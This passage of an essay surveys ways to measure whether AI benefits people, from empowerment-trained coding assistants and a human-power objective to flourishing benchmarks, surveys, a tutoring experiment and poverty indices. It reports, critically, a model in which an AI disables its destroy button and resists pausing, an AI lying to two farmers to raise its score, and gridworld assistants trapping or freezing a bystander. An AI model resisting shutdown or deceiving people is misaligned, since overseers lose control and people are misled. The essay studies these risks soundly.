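where *e* is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least some average success, although *J* need not rise every time *E* does. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The second assumption is a strong one, and it returns below.

### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. Such an assistant often starts well but continues past a point where the programmer had a decision to make, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair part of it.

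If a line of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To teach it this without asking people to rate suggestions, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.91, and all four have 0.46, so the training example ends after the third word.

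In one test, a separate language model took the programmer's role on 554 competition problems. It solved more than twice as many on the first attempt with an assistant built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B as it did with the best alternative.

Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and the same model without the training, whose suggestions were cut off after 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They didn't know which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long, so participants may have preferred it because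 it interrupted them less. In the simulation, the method also beat versions with shorter suggestions, but the participants never tried those.

The study shows which assistant people liked and whose text they kept, but not what they became able to do, so its evidence of empowerment is largely about preferences. For someone learning to program, the predictable lines may be the ones worth practising.

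### When someone else is in the room

An assistant that gives its user more influence may leave other people with less. If Ruth's son is the user, Ruth is a bystander. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it, and a box in the way stopped them.

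The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence over the next three steps than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
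|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards her goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, she started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her never helped the user. Goal-inferring assistants that could freeze her did so whenever she moved near the user, perhaps because her movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The assistants trained on empowerment gained less from freezing her because their estimates of the user's future already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

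These percentages show how often the bystander lost influence, not how much she lost, and they describe very small worlds. Both kinds of assistant were tested on the same layouts in each row, so the percentages do show that the assistant's objective matters.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. The bystander's influence rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered her, and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Equal weighting was one possible choice, and the researchers saw no correct answer about whom to put first.

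### From influence to goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer that takes its idea of power from Sen's capability approach. They think Klyubin's measure is flawed because it ignores whether people know how to get what they want. Someone facing eight unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, has 3 bits of empowerment but may not know which button to press. They therefore measure people's ability to attain goals, given what they know and the mistakes they make.

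In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world in which a person has what they want. The AI needs a long list of possible goals, a model of how the world works, and a model of how a person with any given goal would behave. It doesn't estimate which goals anyone has. The calculation has five steps.

Let *C* be a person's capability to attain a particular goal. If they have already attained it, *C* is 1. Otherwise, *C* is a discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, times the average value of *C* over the possible next states. For example, if *γ* is 0.9 and the person is certain to reach the goal in two steps, *C* is 0.81. If they have an even chance of reaching it in two steps and no chance after that, *C* is 0.405.

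**One person.** The person's power, in bits, is

*I* = log2(*C*1^*ζ* + *C*2^*ζ* + …)

with one term for each possible goal. Someone who can secure any of *k* goals for certain, and no others, has log2 *k* bits, so two goals give 1 bit and eight give 3. The parameter *ζ*, for which the authors suggest 2, gives more credit for reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth log2(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log2(4 × 0.5²), or nothing.

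**Everyone now.** The power of a whole population is

*P* = −log2(2^(−*ξI*1) + 2^(−*ξI*2) + …)

with one term for each person. The terms for people with little power are the largest, so *P* depends mostly on them. A larger *ξ* strengthens this effect.

**Everyone over time.** The AI's objective, *L*, combines the values of *P* at all future moments, giving less weight to distant ones. It favours steady power over a mix of good and bad periods, and predictable power over a gamble.

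The AI chooses its actions at random, favouring those with higher scores. Its chance of choosing an action is proportional to 2^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the long-term human power the AI expects after that action. If *β* is 5, an action worth one bit more than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They recommend it because any formula will miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might damage those aspects.

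The authors derive most of these formulas from axioms. For example, they require that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves *P* unchanged, which rules out a simple average. The proofs don't show whether the axioms describe what people care about.

The list of goals also determines whether the measure reflects conflicts between options. The single parent from the first section can take a job or look after the children, but not both. If the list contains only those two goals, the parent scores 1 bit, the same as someone who could do both at once. Adding "doing both" as a third goal raises that person's score to 1.58 bits and leaves the parent's at 1.

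### Whose loss can be offset?

The effect of *ξ* is easiest to see when each person can achieve some number of goals with certainty. A person who can achieve *k* goals then adds *k*^(−*ξ*) to the sum inside the formula for *P*, and *P* rises when that sum falls. In each case below, the first person loses a goal and the others gain some.

| *ξ* | Goals before | Goals after | Sum before | Sum after | Does *P* rise? |
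|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.001 | No |
| 1 | 10, 10 | 9, 12 | 0.200 | 0.194 | Yes |
| ½ | 2, 2 | 1, 6 | 1.414 | 1.408 | Yes |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 5, 5 | 1.500 | 1.400 | Yes |

In the first row, one person loses their last choice, and no gain to the other can make up for it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, set *ξ* to 1 because of this property. The second row shows that losses to people with plenty of options are easy to offset.

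The last row is more worrying because, with *ξ* at 1, modest gains to just two other people are enough to justify taking away someone's last choice. In general, according to the 2026 paper, gains to *m* other people who each start with 1 bit can never offset such a loss if *m* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Ensuring that gains to a million others could never offset one person's loss would therefore require a *ξ* of about 20, and extending this to everyone else alive would require about 33.

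Settings that high would make the AI nearly ignore anyone slightly better off than the worst-off. With *ξ* at 20, a person with three secure goals adds about 3,300 times less to the sum than a person with two. A fixed threshold of the kind London and Heidari propose protects each person no matter how many others stand to gain, whereas the protection in Heitzig and Potham's formula depends on *ξ*, which somebody has to set with the size of the population in mind.

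### What would such an AI do?

Heitzig and Potham proved several predictions for small invented situations.

Klyubin's measure would favour an AI that offers people as many options as possible. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes as the number of options grows, and the best number is about (*e*^*b* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *b* measures how reliably the person chooses. If *b* is 3 and *ζ* is 2, the best number is about 19.

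| Options offered | Chance of getting the one wanted | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The AI would avoid the menu of 100. But with the suggested *ζ* of 2, a person given the menu it prefers would get what they want only about half the time. This is true for any reasonably reliable chooser. Many people would rather have the menu of five. Raising *ζ* to 10 would reduce the preferred menu to two options and raise the chance of success to 95 per cent, so the choice of *ζ* also needs careful thought.

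The AI would also ask people to confirm some orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order or the wrong confirmation one time in ten, and *γ* is 0.99. Their capability to get the action they intended is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly below 0.96 if it asks twice. So it would ask once and then obey. It would also commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

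The prediction about switching the AI off is less reassuring. In the model, the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working pause button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit. But pausing the AI removes its help for a while, and destroying it removes that help permanently. Under most settings, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button on. In one calculation, where the AI's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, the AI leaves the pause button on only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

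So the more useful the AI is according to its own model, the more reason it has to stop people from pausing it. An AI that overestimated its usefulness would be especially hard to stop, just when people most needed the button. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this resistance is undesirable, because the AI resists only when doing so raises human power as their formula measures it. That defence assumes that the formula and the AI's model are both right. They also suggest having the AI plan for a small chance that it will start working against human power, though they don't show that this would keep the destroy button working.

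Other predictions are informal. The AI would tend to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to divide resources roughly evenly. It would hand over something dangerous only if its model predicted that the person probably wouldn't use it to hurt themselves. It might gain power by accident, for instance if it did research whose results only it could understand.

The AI might also mislead people about one another. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if they think the other is doing so. If each expects the other not to, the well runs dry and both lose options. An AI could raise *L* by falsely telling each farmer that the other has already cut back. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. Without this penalty, honesty counts in the formula only where it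 helps people attain goals.

The only experiment is in the 2025 paper, and it used a simpler version of the formula. A simulated robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, with a locked door between the person and a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, because its list of possible goals included every open square. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can help someone without guessing their goal. But the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the formula divides power between people. It also didn't test the predictions about pausing or deception. Heitzig and Potham plan further work on estimating their measures in larger settings.

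### Should every goal count the same?

When people can secure goals for certain, Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks their situations by the number of goals alone. Economists have studied this way of measuring freedom since Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to it:

1. Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
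2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

The axioms imply that the menu {see a doctor, go to school} offers the same freedom as {watch a comedy, watch a thriller}. By the first axiom, seeing a doctor alone offers the same freedom as watching a comedy alone. By the third, adding school to both keeps them equal, so {doctor, school} = {comedy, school}. School alone also equals the thriller alone, so adding the comedy to both gives {comedy, school} = {comedy, thriller}. The same steps show that any two menus of the same size are equal, and the second and third axioms together make every extra option an improvement. Only the number of options can therefore matter, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called "naive".

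In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), James Foster, who co-developed the Alkire-Foster method, traced the result to the first axiom. When he weakened the other two, the only rankings left were ones that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Avoiding the result therefore means giving up the claim that all single options are equal, which is the claim Sen objects to. Sen defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve things that people value and have reason to value, so a doctor and a comedy can't count the same merely because each is one option.

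Heitzig and Potham's first axiom for individual power has the same effect, because it makes power depend on how attainable goals are, regardless of what they are. Suppose someone can secure four goals: seeing a doctor and watching any of three films. An AI that closes the clinic and adds two films raises the number of goals to five and the person's power from 2 bits to 2.32. In a richer model, losing the clinic would put many later goals out of reach, so the AI would probably keep it open. The clinic would then count because it helps people reach other goals, not because health is valuable in itself.

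People also give up options for good reasons. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer holidays to choose from, and that no one wants an assistant to discourage people from having children.

The best defence of counting all options equally is that we may not know what people want. Foster discusses a person who doesn't yet know what she will prefer, and notes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, valuing a menu by the best option it will provide can lead back to counting the options. An AI with no information about what people want might reasonably treat all goals alike. But designers always know something about what people want, such as that almost everybody wants to be able to see a doctor and almost nobody wants to be assaulted.

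Someone has to decide what counts as one goal, even if the AI is completely neutral between goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may include many variations of some goals and few of others. They suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every state in the AI's model as a possible goal. The level of detail in the model then sets the weights. If the model distinguishes a hundred shades of wall paint but only two states of health, being able to redecorate counts as far more power than being able to recover from an illness. The global MPI also relies on counting, but its designers first chose which ten indicators to count and how much weight to give each.

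Foster describes a less arbitrary alternative. It ranks one menu above another only if the first does at least as well under every preference the person might plausibly have. A third film adds nothing if nobody would ever choose it. However, this rule leaves many pairs of menus unranked. A statistical office can report that two countries are not comparable, but Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a score for every state it might bring about.

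They suggest another compromise, in which the AI gradually learns people's goals and gives those more weight. This would stop it from closing the clinic to add films, but it would also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, because a woman who has learned not to want schooling would teach the AI that schooling matters little to her. To avoid that, somebody would have to choose the weights on other grounds, and the AI's designers would face the same dispute over lists and weights as the designers of the HDI and the global MPI.

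## How is AI's benefit to people being measured now?

Heitzig and Potham have tested their measure only on a simulated person in a small grid. Researchers who want to know whether AI benefits real people use more direct methods. Some score a model's responses, and others ask people how they feel about AI or what they expect from it. A few test what people can do once they no longer have the AI. These methods can give conflicting results for the same tool.

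### Scoring what a model says

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested 28 language models on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions. Gloo, a technology company, directed the work. Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health and finances. VanderWeele regarded religious community as one route to flourishing, not a component of it, but Hilliard and colleagues added faith as the seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

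About 69 per cent of the questions have a fixed answer, and many come from existing exams. The health questions test knowledge of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. One question about character asks whether helping a friend escape from prison is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The remaining questions ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Other language models, each acting as an expert in one dimension, mark the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it, including whether someone could act on it. Advice that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, enough to reduce its mark to zero.

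Each dimension has three component scores. One is the percentage of fixed-answer questions the model gets right, and another is its average mark for advice in that dimension. The third is its average mark for advice on other subjects that touches on the dimension. An answer about retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family, for instance, also gets a mark for relationships. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three. OpenAI's o3 had component scores of 74, 43 and 25 for faith, so its faith score was

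(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) = 43

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is meant to keep a high score in one dimension from hiding a low score in another. The best model, o3, scored 72, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. No model reached 90, the threshold that Hilliard and colleagues set for strong alignment and call "somewhat arbitrary".

The type of average made little difference to o3's score, which would have been 73 with an arithmetic mean. The choice of dimensions mattered more. Every model scored between 26 and 43 on faith, and without that dimension o3 would have scored 78.

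The results for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, cast doubt on the judges. It got 23 per cent of the health exam questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, almost as much as the 92 they gave o3, which got 78 per cent of the exam questions right. The geometric mean lowers the small model's health score to 54, so the final result does reflect its poor exam performance. But the judges' marks seem to depend more on how the advice reads than on the model's medical knowledge. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare the judges with human experts. They also note that one judge was an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models.

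The benchmark gives a refusal the same minimum score as a harmful answer, so a model that only told someone to see a doctor could score as badly as one that gave dangerous advice.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model's individual answers were good, not that they improved the lives of the people who read them. A lonely user might get excellent advice about making friends, then spend the evening talking to the model instead. Hilliard and colleagues say researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether a model's advice helps them flourish. The study's scores are also from 2025, and companies have since replaced the leading models with much more capable ones.

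### Asking people

For its 2025 report, UNDP surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), interviewers telephoned people everywhere except Germany and the United States, where respondents answered online. A telephone survey misses people without a phone, who are among the least likely to use AI.

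UNDP's questionnaire, *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025), covers recent use of AI, likely future use, trust, work, and control over one's life. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) reports the following figures for use, averaged across education, health and work.

| Countries, by HDI group | Used AI in the past 30 days | Expect to use it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 14.4% | 66.1% |
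| High | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Very high | 19.0% | 45.9% |

UNDP treats the gap between the columns as the expected increase in use, but the two questions cover different periods. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice twice a year would usually answer no to the first and yes to the second, even if they didn't intend to use it more.

Most respondents were hopeful about AI's effect on work. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, 64 per cent were confident that AI would make them more productive, and six in ten expected it to create job opportunities. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, reports that half thought their jobs could be automated, but only 13 per cent believed that AI could lead to job losses. One question was whether AI will significantly change or replace the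 respondent's current job, so a yes could mean that the respondent expected the job to improve or to disappear.

These answers are forecasts, often by people with little experience of what they were forecasting. They are useful to a government that wants to know how the public will receive AI, but they can't show whether AI has helped anyone.

Two other questions come closer to measuring capability. They ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much choice and control they have over their lives now, and how much they expect to have in five years as digital technologies, including AI, become more common. Older people were more likely than younger people to expect to lose control. UNDP attributes this to AI, but the second question doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of aging, since a 78-year-old may expect to have less control at 83 because of their health. People who have never had much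 control may also rate a little of it highly.

Self-reports are much more informative when researchers randomly assign people to AI systems. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their face-to-face social life and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have recorded the second result as a success.

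### Testing people after the tool is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger learning experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems, then sat a test on the same material without notes or computers.

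The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups for the practice period. One group had only its books and notes. Another could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The third had a tutoring version of the same model. The researchers had given it the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and had instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

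| Group | Practice score, compared with no chatbot | Test score without the tool, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Both chatbots helped students during practice, and the school would have judged them a great success if it had measured only that. But the ordinary chatbot lowered students' scores on the later test. Many had asked it for the answer. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better on the test than those who had worked from books.

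Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the test. A satisfaction survey would have missed both results.

The experiment covered one subject at one school, and students took the test right after practice, so the results don't show what they remembered months later. The ordinary chatbot also got only about half the problems right. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would help students who study the solutions but might make copying more tempting.

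Few studies are designed to answer such questions. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52, or 3 per cent, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which fits the Turkish results, but neither use helped consistently. Such evidence is even scarcer in medicine. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health, or on the quality or efficiency of care. It also reports meaningful gains in learning and skills from AI tutoring programmes in several countries.

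A test taken without the chatbot comes closer to measuring a student's capability than a practice score earned with it, which mixes what she can do with what the chatbot can do. The test reflects only the skill she can use on her own in a shop, a job interview or next year's maths class. It still records an achievement rather than a capability, and a bored student may fail a test she could have passed. But random assignment should spread bored students across the groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference of 17 per cent.

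### When access is part of the ability

The unaided test can also understate a tool's benefit. Nobody would judge a wheelchair by how well its owner moves without it, or test whether a blind person can read letters after taking away the software that reads them aloud. Capabilities in Sen's sense depend on resources as well as skills, as in his example of the bicycle.

Lasting access to AI should therefore count as part of a person's capability in some cases. Her access has to be secure, meaning that the tool works when she needs it, she can afford it, and nobody can take it away arbitrarily. She also has to be able to use it well enough to notice serious mistakes, which the students who copied wrong answers could not do. A farmer with a dependable forecasting service can plan for the weather even if he couldn't produce a forecast himself.

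Whether an aid is enough also depends on what the ability is for. A reliable translation is enough for a tenant who wants to understand a letter from her landlord, but not if she wants to learn the language so that she can talk to her neighbours. Schools teach arithmetic partly for later learning, so a student who can get answers only from a chatbot may lack the basis for algebra. But not every aid weakens the skill it replaces. UNDP points out that mathematics achievement in the United States did not decline after calculators entered the classroom.

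An invented example shows how much depends on secure access. Dara has learned to rely on AI and scores 80 on a task with it but 40 without it. Emil has learned to do the task unaided and always scores 50. If the AI is available for a share *p* of the time, Dara's average is

80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*

Dara does better than Emil on average as long as *p* is above one quarter. But if the task requires at least 45, she fails whenever the AI is unavailable, while Emil never fails. Someone who cares about average performance will prefer Dara's position unless the service is very poor. Someone who thinks people are owed a secure minimum, as Nussbaum does, will want to know how often the connection fails and what happens to Dara when it does. Testing people with and without the tool, and recording how reliably they can get it, would inform both judgments.

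### The same tool in different places

The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity and more than two thirds have no dependable internet access. Electricity and internet access are environmental conversion factors, and lacking them limits what a student can do with a chatbot, even one that is free to download. Literacy is a personal conversion factor. Nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text, so a tutor that communicates in writing would be of little use to most of them.

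Usage figures show part of the gap between richer and poorer countries. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. These are shares of internet users, so the gap between whole populations is wider. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that 2.2 billion people are offline.

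Language limits the benefit even for people who are online. A few languages dominate the text used to train models, and governments in poorer countries list poor support for local languages among the main barriers to using AI in public services, along with gaps in skills and connectivity. A model can also be fluent in a language but poorly suited to the society where it is spoken. UNDP found that ChatGPT's answers are culturally closer to those of people in countries with a very high HDI. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their benchmark, whose judges were trained mainly on English text. A model's score of 72 is therefore weak evidence of the quality of advice a Bengali speaker would get, and even weaker evidence of whether she could act on it.

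The World Bank recommends what it calls small AI, meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. A voice service can reach a farmer who can't read and has no smartphone, so a tool's design can make up for some missing conversion factors.

Farmers' responses to a weather forecasting system in the Indian state of Telangana show why it is worth measuring what people do with such a tool. Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms after receiving the forecasts, while others made net savings of up to $560 each. These are the largest effects, not typical ones. Counting users wouldn't distinguish these two groups, and the average change in spending could be close to zero even if nearly every farmer had made a better decision. To find out whether the forecasts helped, researchers have to compare the results of farmers who received them with those of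 similar farmers who didn't.

### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want to combine many kinds of evidence in one figure. Two of them work at the Harvard programme that VanderWeele directs, and the third works at the consulting and insurance firm WTW. Their "return on flourishing" imitates the return on a financial investment:

RoF = (*F*after − *F*before) / *C*

Here *C* is the cost of an AI system or policy, and *F* is a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The weights add up to 1.

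Ruan and colleagues don't give values for the weights, but they say that the weights should reflect a society's preferences and that stakeholders should help set them. They also give no values for a second set of weights, which determines how much each person counts in the total, so that a loss to a badly off worker can matter more than a gain to a rich one. Nobody can calculate the return for an actual AI system without values for both sets.

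The choice of weights can determine whether *F* rises or falls. Suppose an AI system raises workers' financial well-being by 6 points, lowers their relational well-being by 4 because they now work alone, and changes nothing else. If each dimension has a weight of one sixth, *F* rises by (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. If finances have a weight of 0.1 and relationships 0.3, *F* falls by 0.6.

The proposal doesn't come with a dataset either. Its illustrative indicators include sleep quality, debt, loneliness, volunteering and biodiversity. Several are ambiguous. For example, greater use of mental-health services could mean that more people are distressed or that help has become easier to get. UNDP's goalposts put income and life expectancy on a common scale, but Ruan and colleagues don't say how to compare a change in loneliness with a loss of biodiversity.

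Their formula also omits the comparison they call for between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. It subtracts the earlier value of *F* from the later one. If *F* falls from 60 to 58 in offices that adopt an AI system and from 60 to 55 in similar offices that don't, the formula gives the system a negative return, although comparing the two groups suggests that the system prevented a loss of 3 points.

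A weighted sum brings back the perfect substitutability that UNDP removed from the HDI in 2010. Ruan and colleagues address this with rules that apply alongside the total. A company should normally expand its use of an AI system only if the return is positive compared with what would have happened anyway, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights and measures, and the system must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. The result for the system that isolates workers would probably not hold under other weights, though somebody would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

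They illustrate the rules with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, starting with some offices so that the others can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. These results would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the proposed rules, the company would have to redesign the jobs and measure again, perhaps after guaranteeing retraining or giving workers more say.

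Ruan and colleagues make clear that these numbers are invented. They describe their equations as normative and analytical, say they have not calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and warn against using the measure as a ready-made reward for an AI system. The staggered rollout is the most useful part of the proposal for now, because a company could carry it out and publish the result for each dimension before anyone agreed on the weights.

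## What happens when a measure of benefit becomes a target?

Ruan and colleagues can wait to make their return on flourishing a target until they have tested it. Governments can't wait as easily because they have to divide up a budget every year, and some have used a poverty index as a guide. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* quotes Wolff and De-Shalit, who think an overall index of disadvantage "seems inescapable" for decisions like these.

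### Budgets guided by an index

Balcázar, Malásquez and colleagues report that several countries now use a multidimensional poverty index to design policies, monitor programmes and target the poorest groups. In Colombia, each new government must get a binding development plan through Congress. Zavaleta and Angulo (2017), in *National Roundtable and Dashboard for Poverty Reduction in Colombia*, explain that the plan set a target for the index's headcount ratio, the share of people counted as poor. Officials derived the target by simulating the effect of planned spending. According to MPPN, the target was to cut the ratio from 30.4 per cent in 2010 to 22.5 per cent in 2014. A committee headed by the president tracked all 15 indicators separately, with a red, yellow or green light for each.

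Measured poverty in Colombia has since fallen a long way. Colombia One's *Colombia Recorded 5.2 Million People Living in Multidimensional Poverty in 2025* gives the latest rate as 6.3 per cent in urban centres and 22.4 per cent in rural areas, so even the rural rate is now below the national rate of 2010. It is hard to say how much the targets contributed, because much else changed in those fifteen years.

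In 2016, Costa Rica's president told the social ministries to use a new poverty index of 19 indicators when they allocated money. Officials began with seven institutions, chosen mainly because their programmes could improve the indicators that contributed most to the index. Before the institutions set their 2017 budgets, analysts ran 10,000 simulations of the programmes' effect. In each one, they removed deprivations from some of the poor households in the national household survey and recalculated the poverty rate. *The MPI as a Tool for Achieving Poverty Reduction Goals* (Fernández Arauz, 2019) reports a predicted fall of between 1.79 and 2.14 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent of households. The prediction assumed that every new benefit would go to a household that was poor by the index, although most institutions had been selecting people by income.

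Conconi, Hernández-Licona and Pinilla-Roncancio (2025) report in *Budget Allocation using National Multidimensional Poverty Indices* that multidimensional poverty fell from 21.7 to 18.8 per cent between 2014 and 2018, and rural poverty from 30.3 to 24.1 per cent. They credit the new way of budgeting, but I doubt that it explains the whole fall. If their figures are comparable with Fernández Arauz's, about two fifths of the national fall had happened by 2016, before the first of these budgets. People also had to apply for most of the benefits, so part of the fall may be due to the caseworkers who visited poor households and helped them to claim.

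Mexico had an official multidimensional measure of poverty from 2009 but didn't use it to guide the budget until 2015. By then the number of poor people had risen, from 49.5 million in 2008 to 55.3 million in 2014. CONEVAL, an independent evaluation agency, was already sorting almost 250 social programmes each year by how likely they were to reduce poverty. From 2016 the government favoured the programmes that CONEVAL rated as useful, and it offered money to states that did the same. Conconi and colleagues say there are no public records of how officials reached the final decisions, so outsiders can't check how closely they followed the ratings.

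### The incentive near the cutoff

Colombia's national target was a headcount, and Costa Rica's simulation recalculated only the headcount, not intensity. An official judged by the headcount has a reason to help households close to the poverty line, the same reason a government would give its only toilet to Jomo instead of Kiran.

Using *M0* weakens this incentive, but Santos, Lustig and Miranda Zanetti point out in *Counting and Accounting* that *M0* can fall when inequality among poor people grows. Suppose that two of four people are poor, one with two of four possible deprivations and the other with three, and that two deprivations are enough to count as poor. If one deprivation passes from the first person to the second, the second has all four, but the first no longer counts as poor, so *M0* falls from 0.31 to 0.25.

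Santos and colleagues also propose a score for governments, which divides the fall in poverty they achieved by the largest fall they could have achieved with the same money. Calculating it requires deciding what the best use of the money would have been. Most benefits go to whole households, and *M0* counts people, so connecting a household of six to clean water lowers the index three times as much as connecting an equally deprived household of two. A government that wants the largest fall in the index will therefore favour big families, while one that gives priority to the most deprived may not. Santos and colleagues calculate the score under each of these priorities.

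Officials may also falsify the figures. A mayor whose grant rises with local poverty has a reason to exaggerate it, and a minister with a target for reducing poverty has a reason to understate it. Conconi and colleagues want allocation formulas to avoid perverse incentives and to use data that people inside and outside the government can't manipulate. These concerns are based on reasoning about incentives, not on documented fraud. Costa Rica had some protection because its statistics institute ran the survey while other institutions spent the money.

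### An objective with something missing

Honest data would not solve another problem. Every index leaves something out, and money spent on what it covers is not available for the rest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, because both have to turn an intended goal into rules that capture only part of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system pursues such a partial goal as far as it can. Their model makes four assumptions:

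- The world has a number of attributes that people value, and its overall value rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point raising one means lowering another.
- The system's objective covers only some of the attributes, and it rises with each one it covers.
- The system goes on improving its objective until it can go no higher, or without end if there is no limit.

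Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

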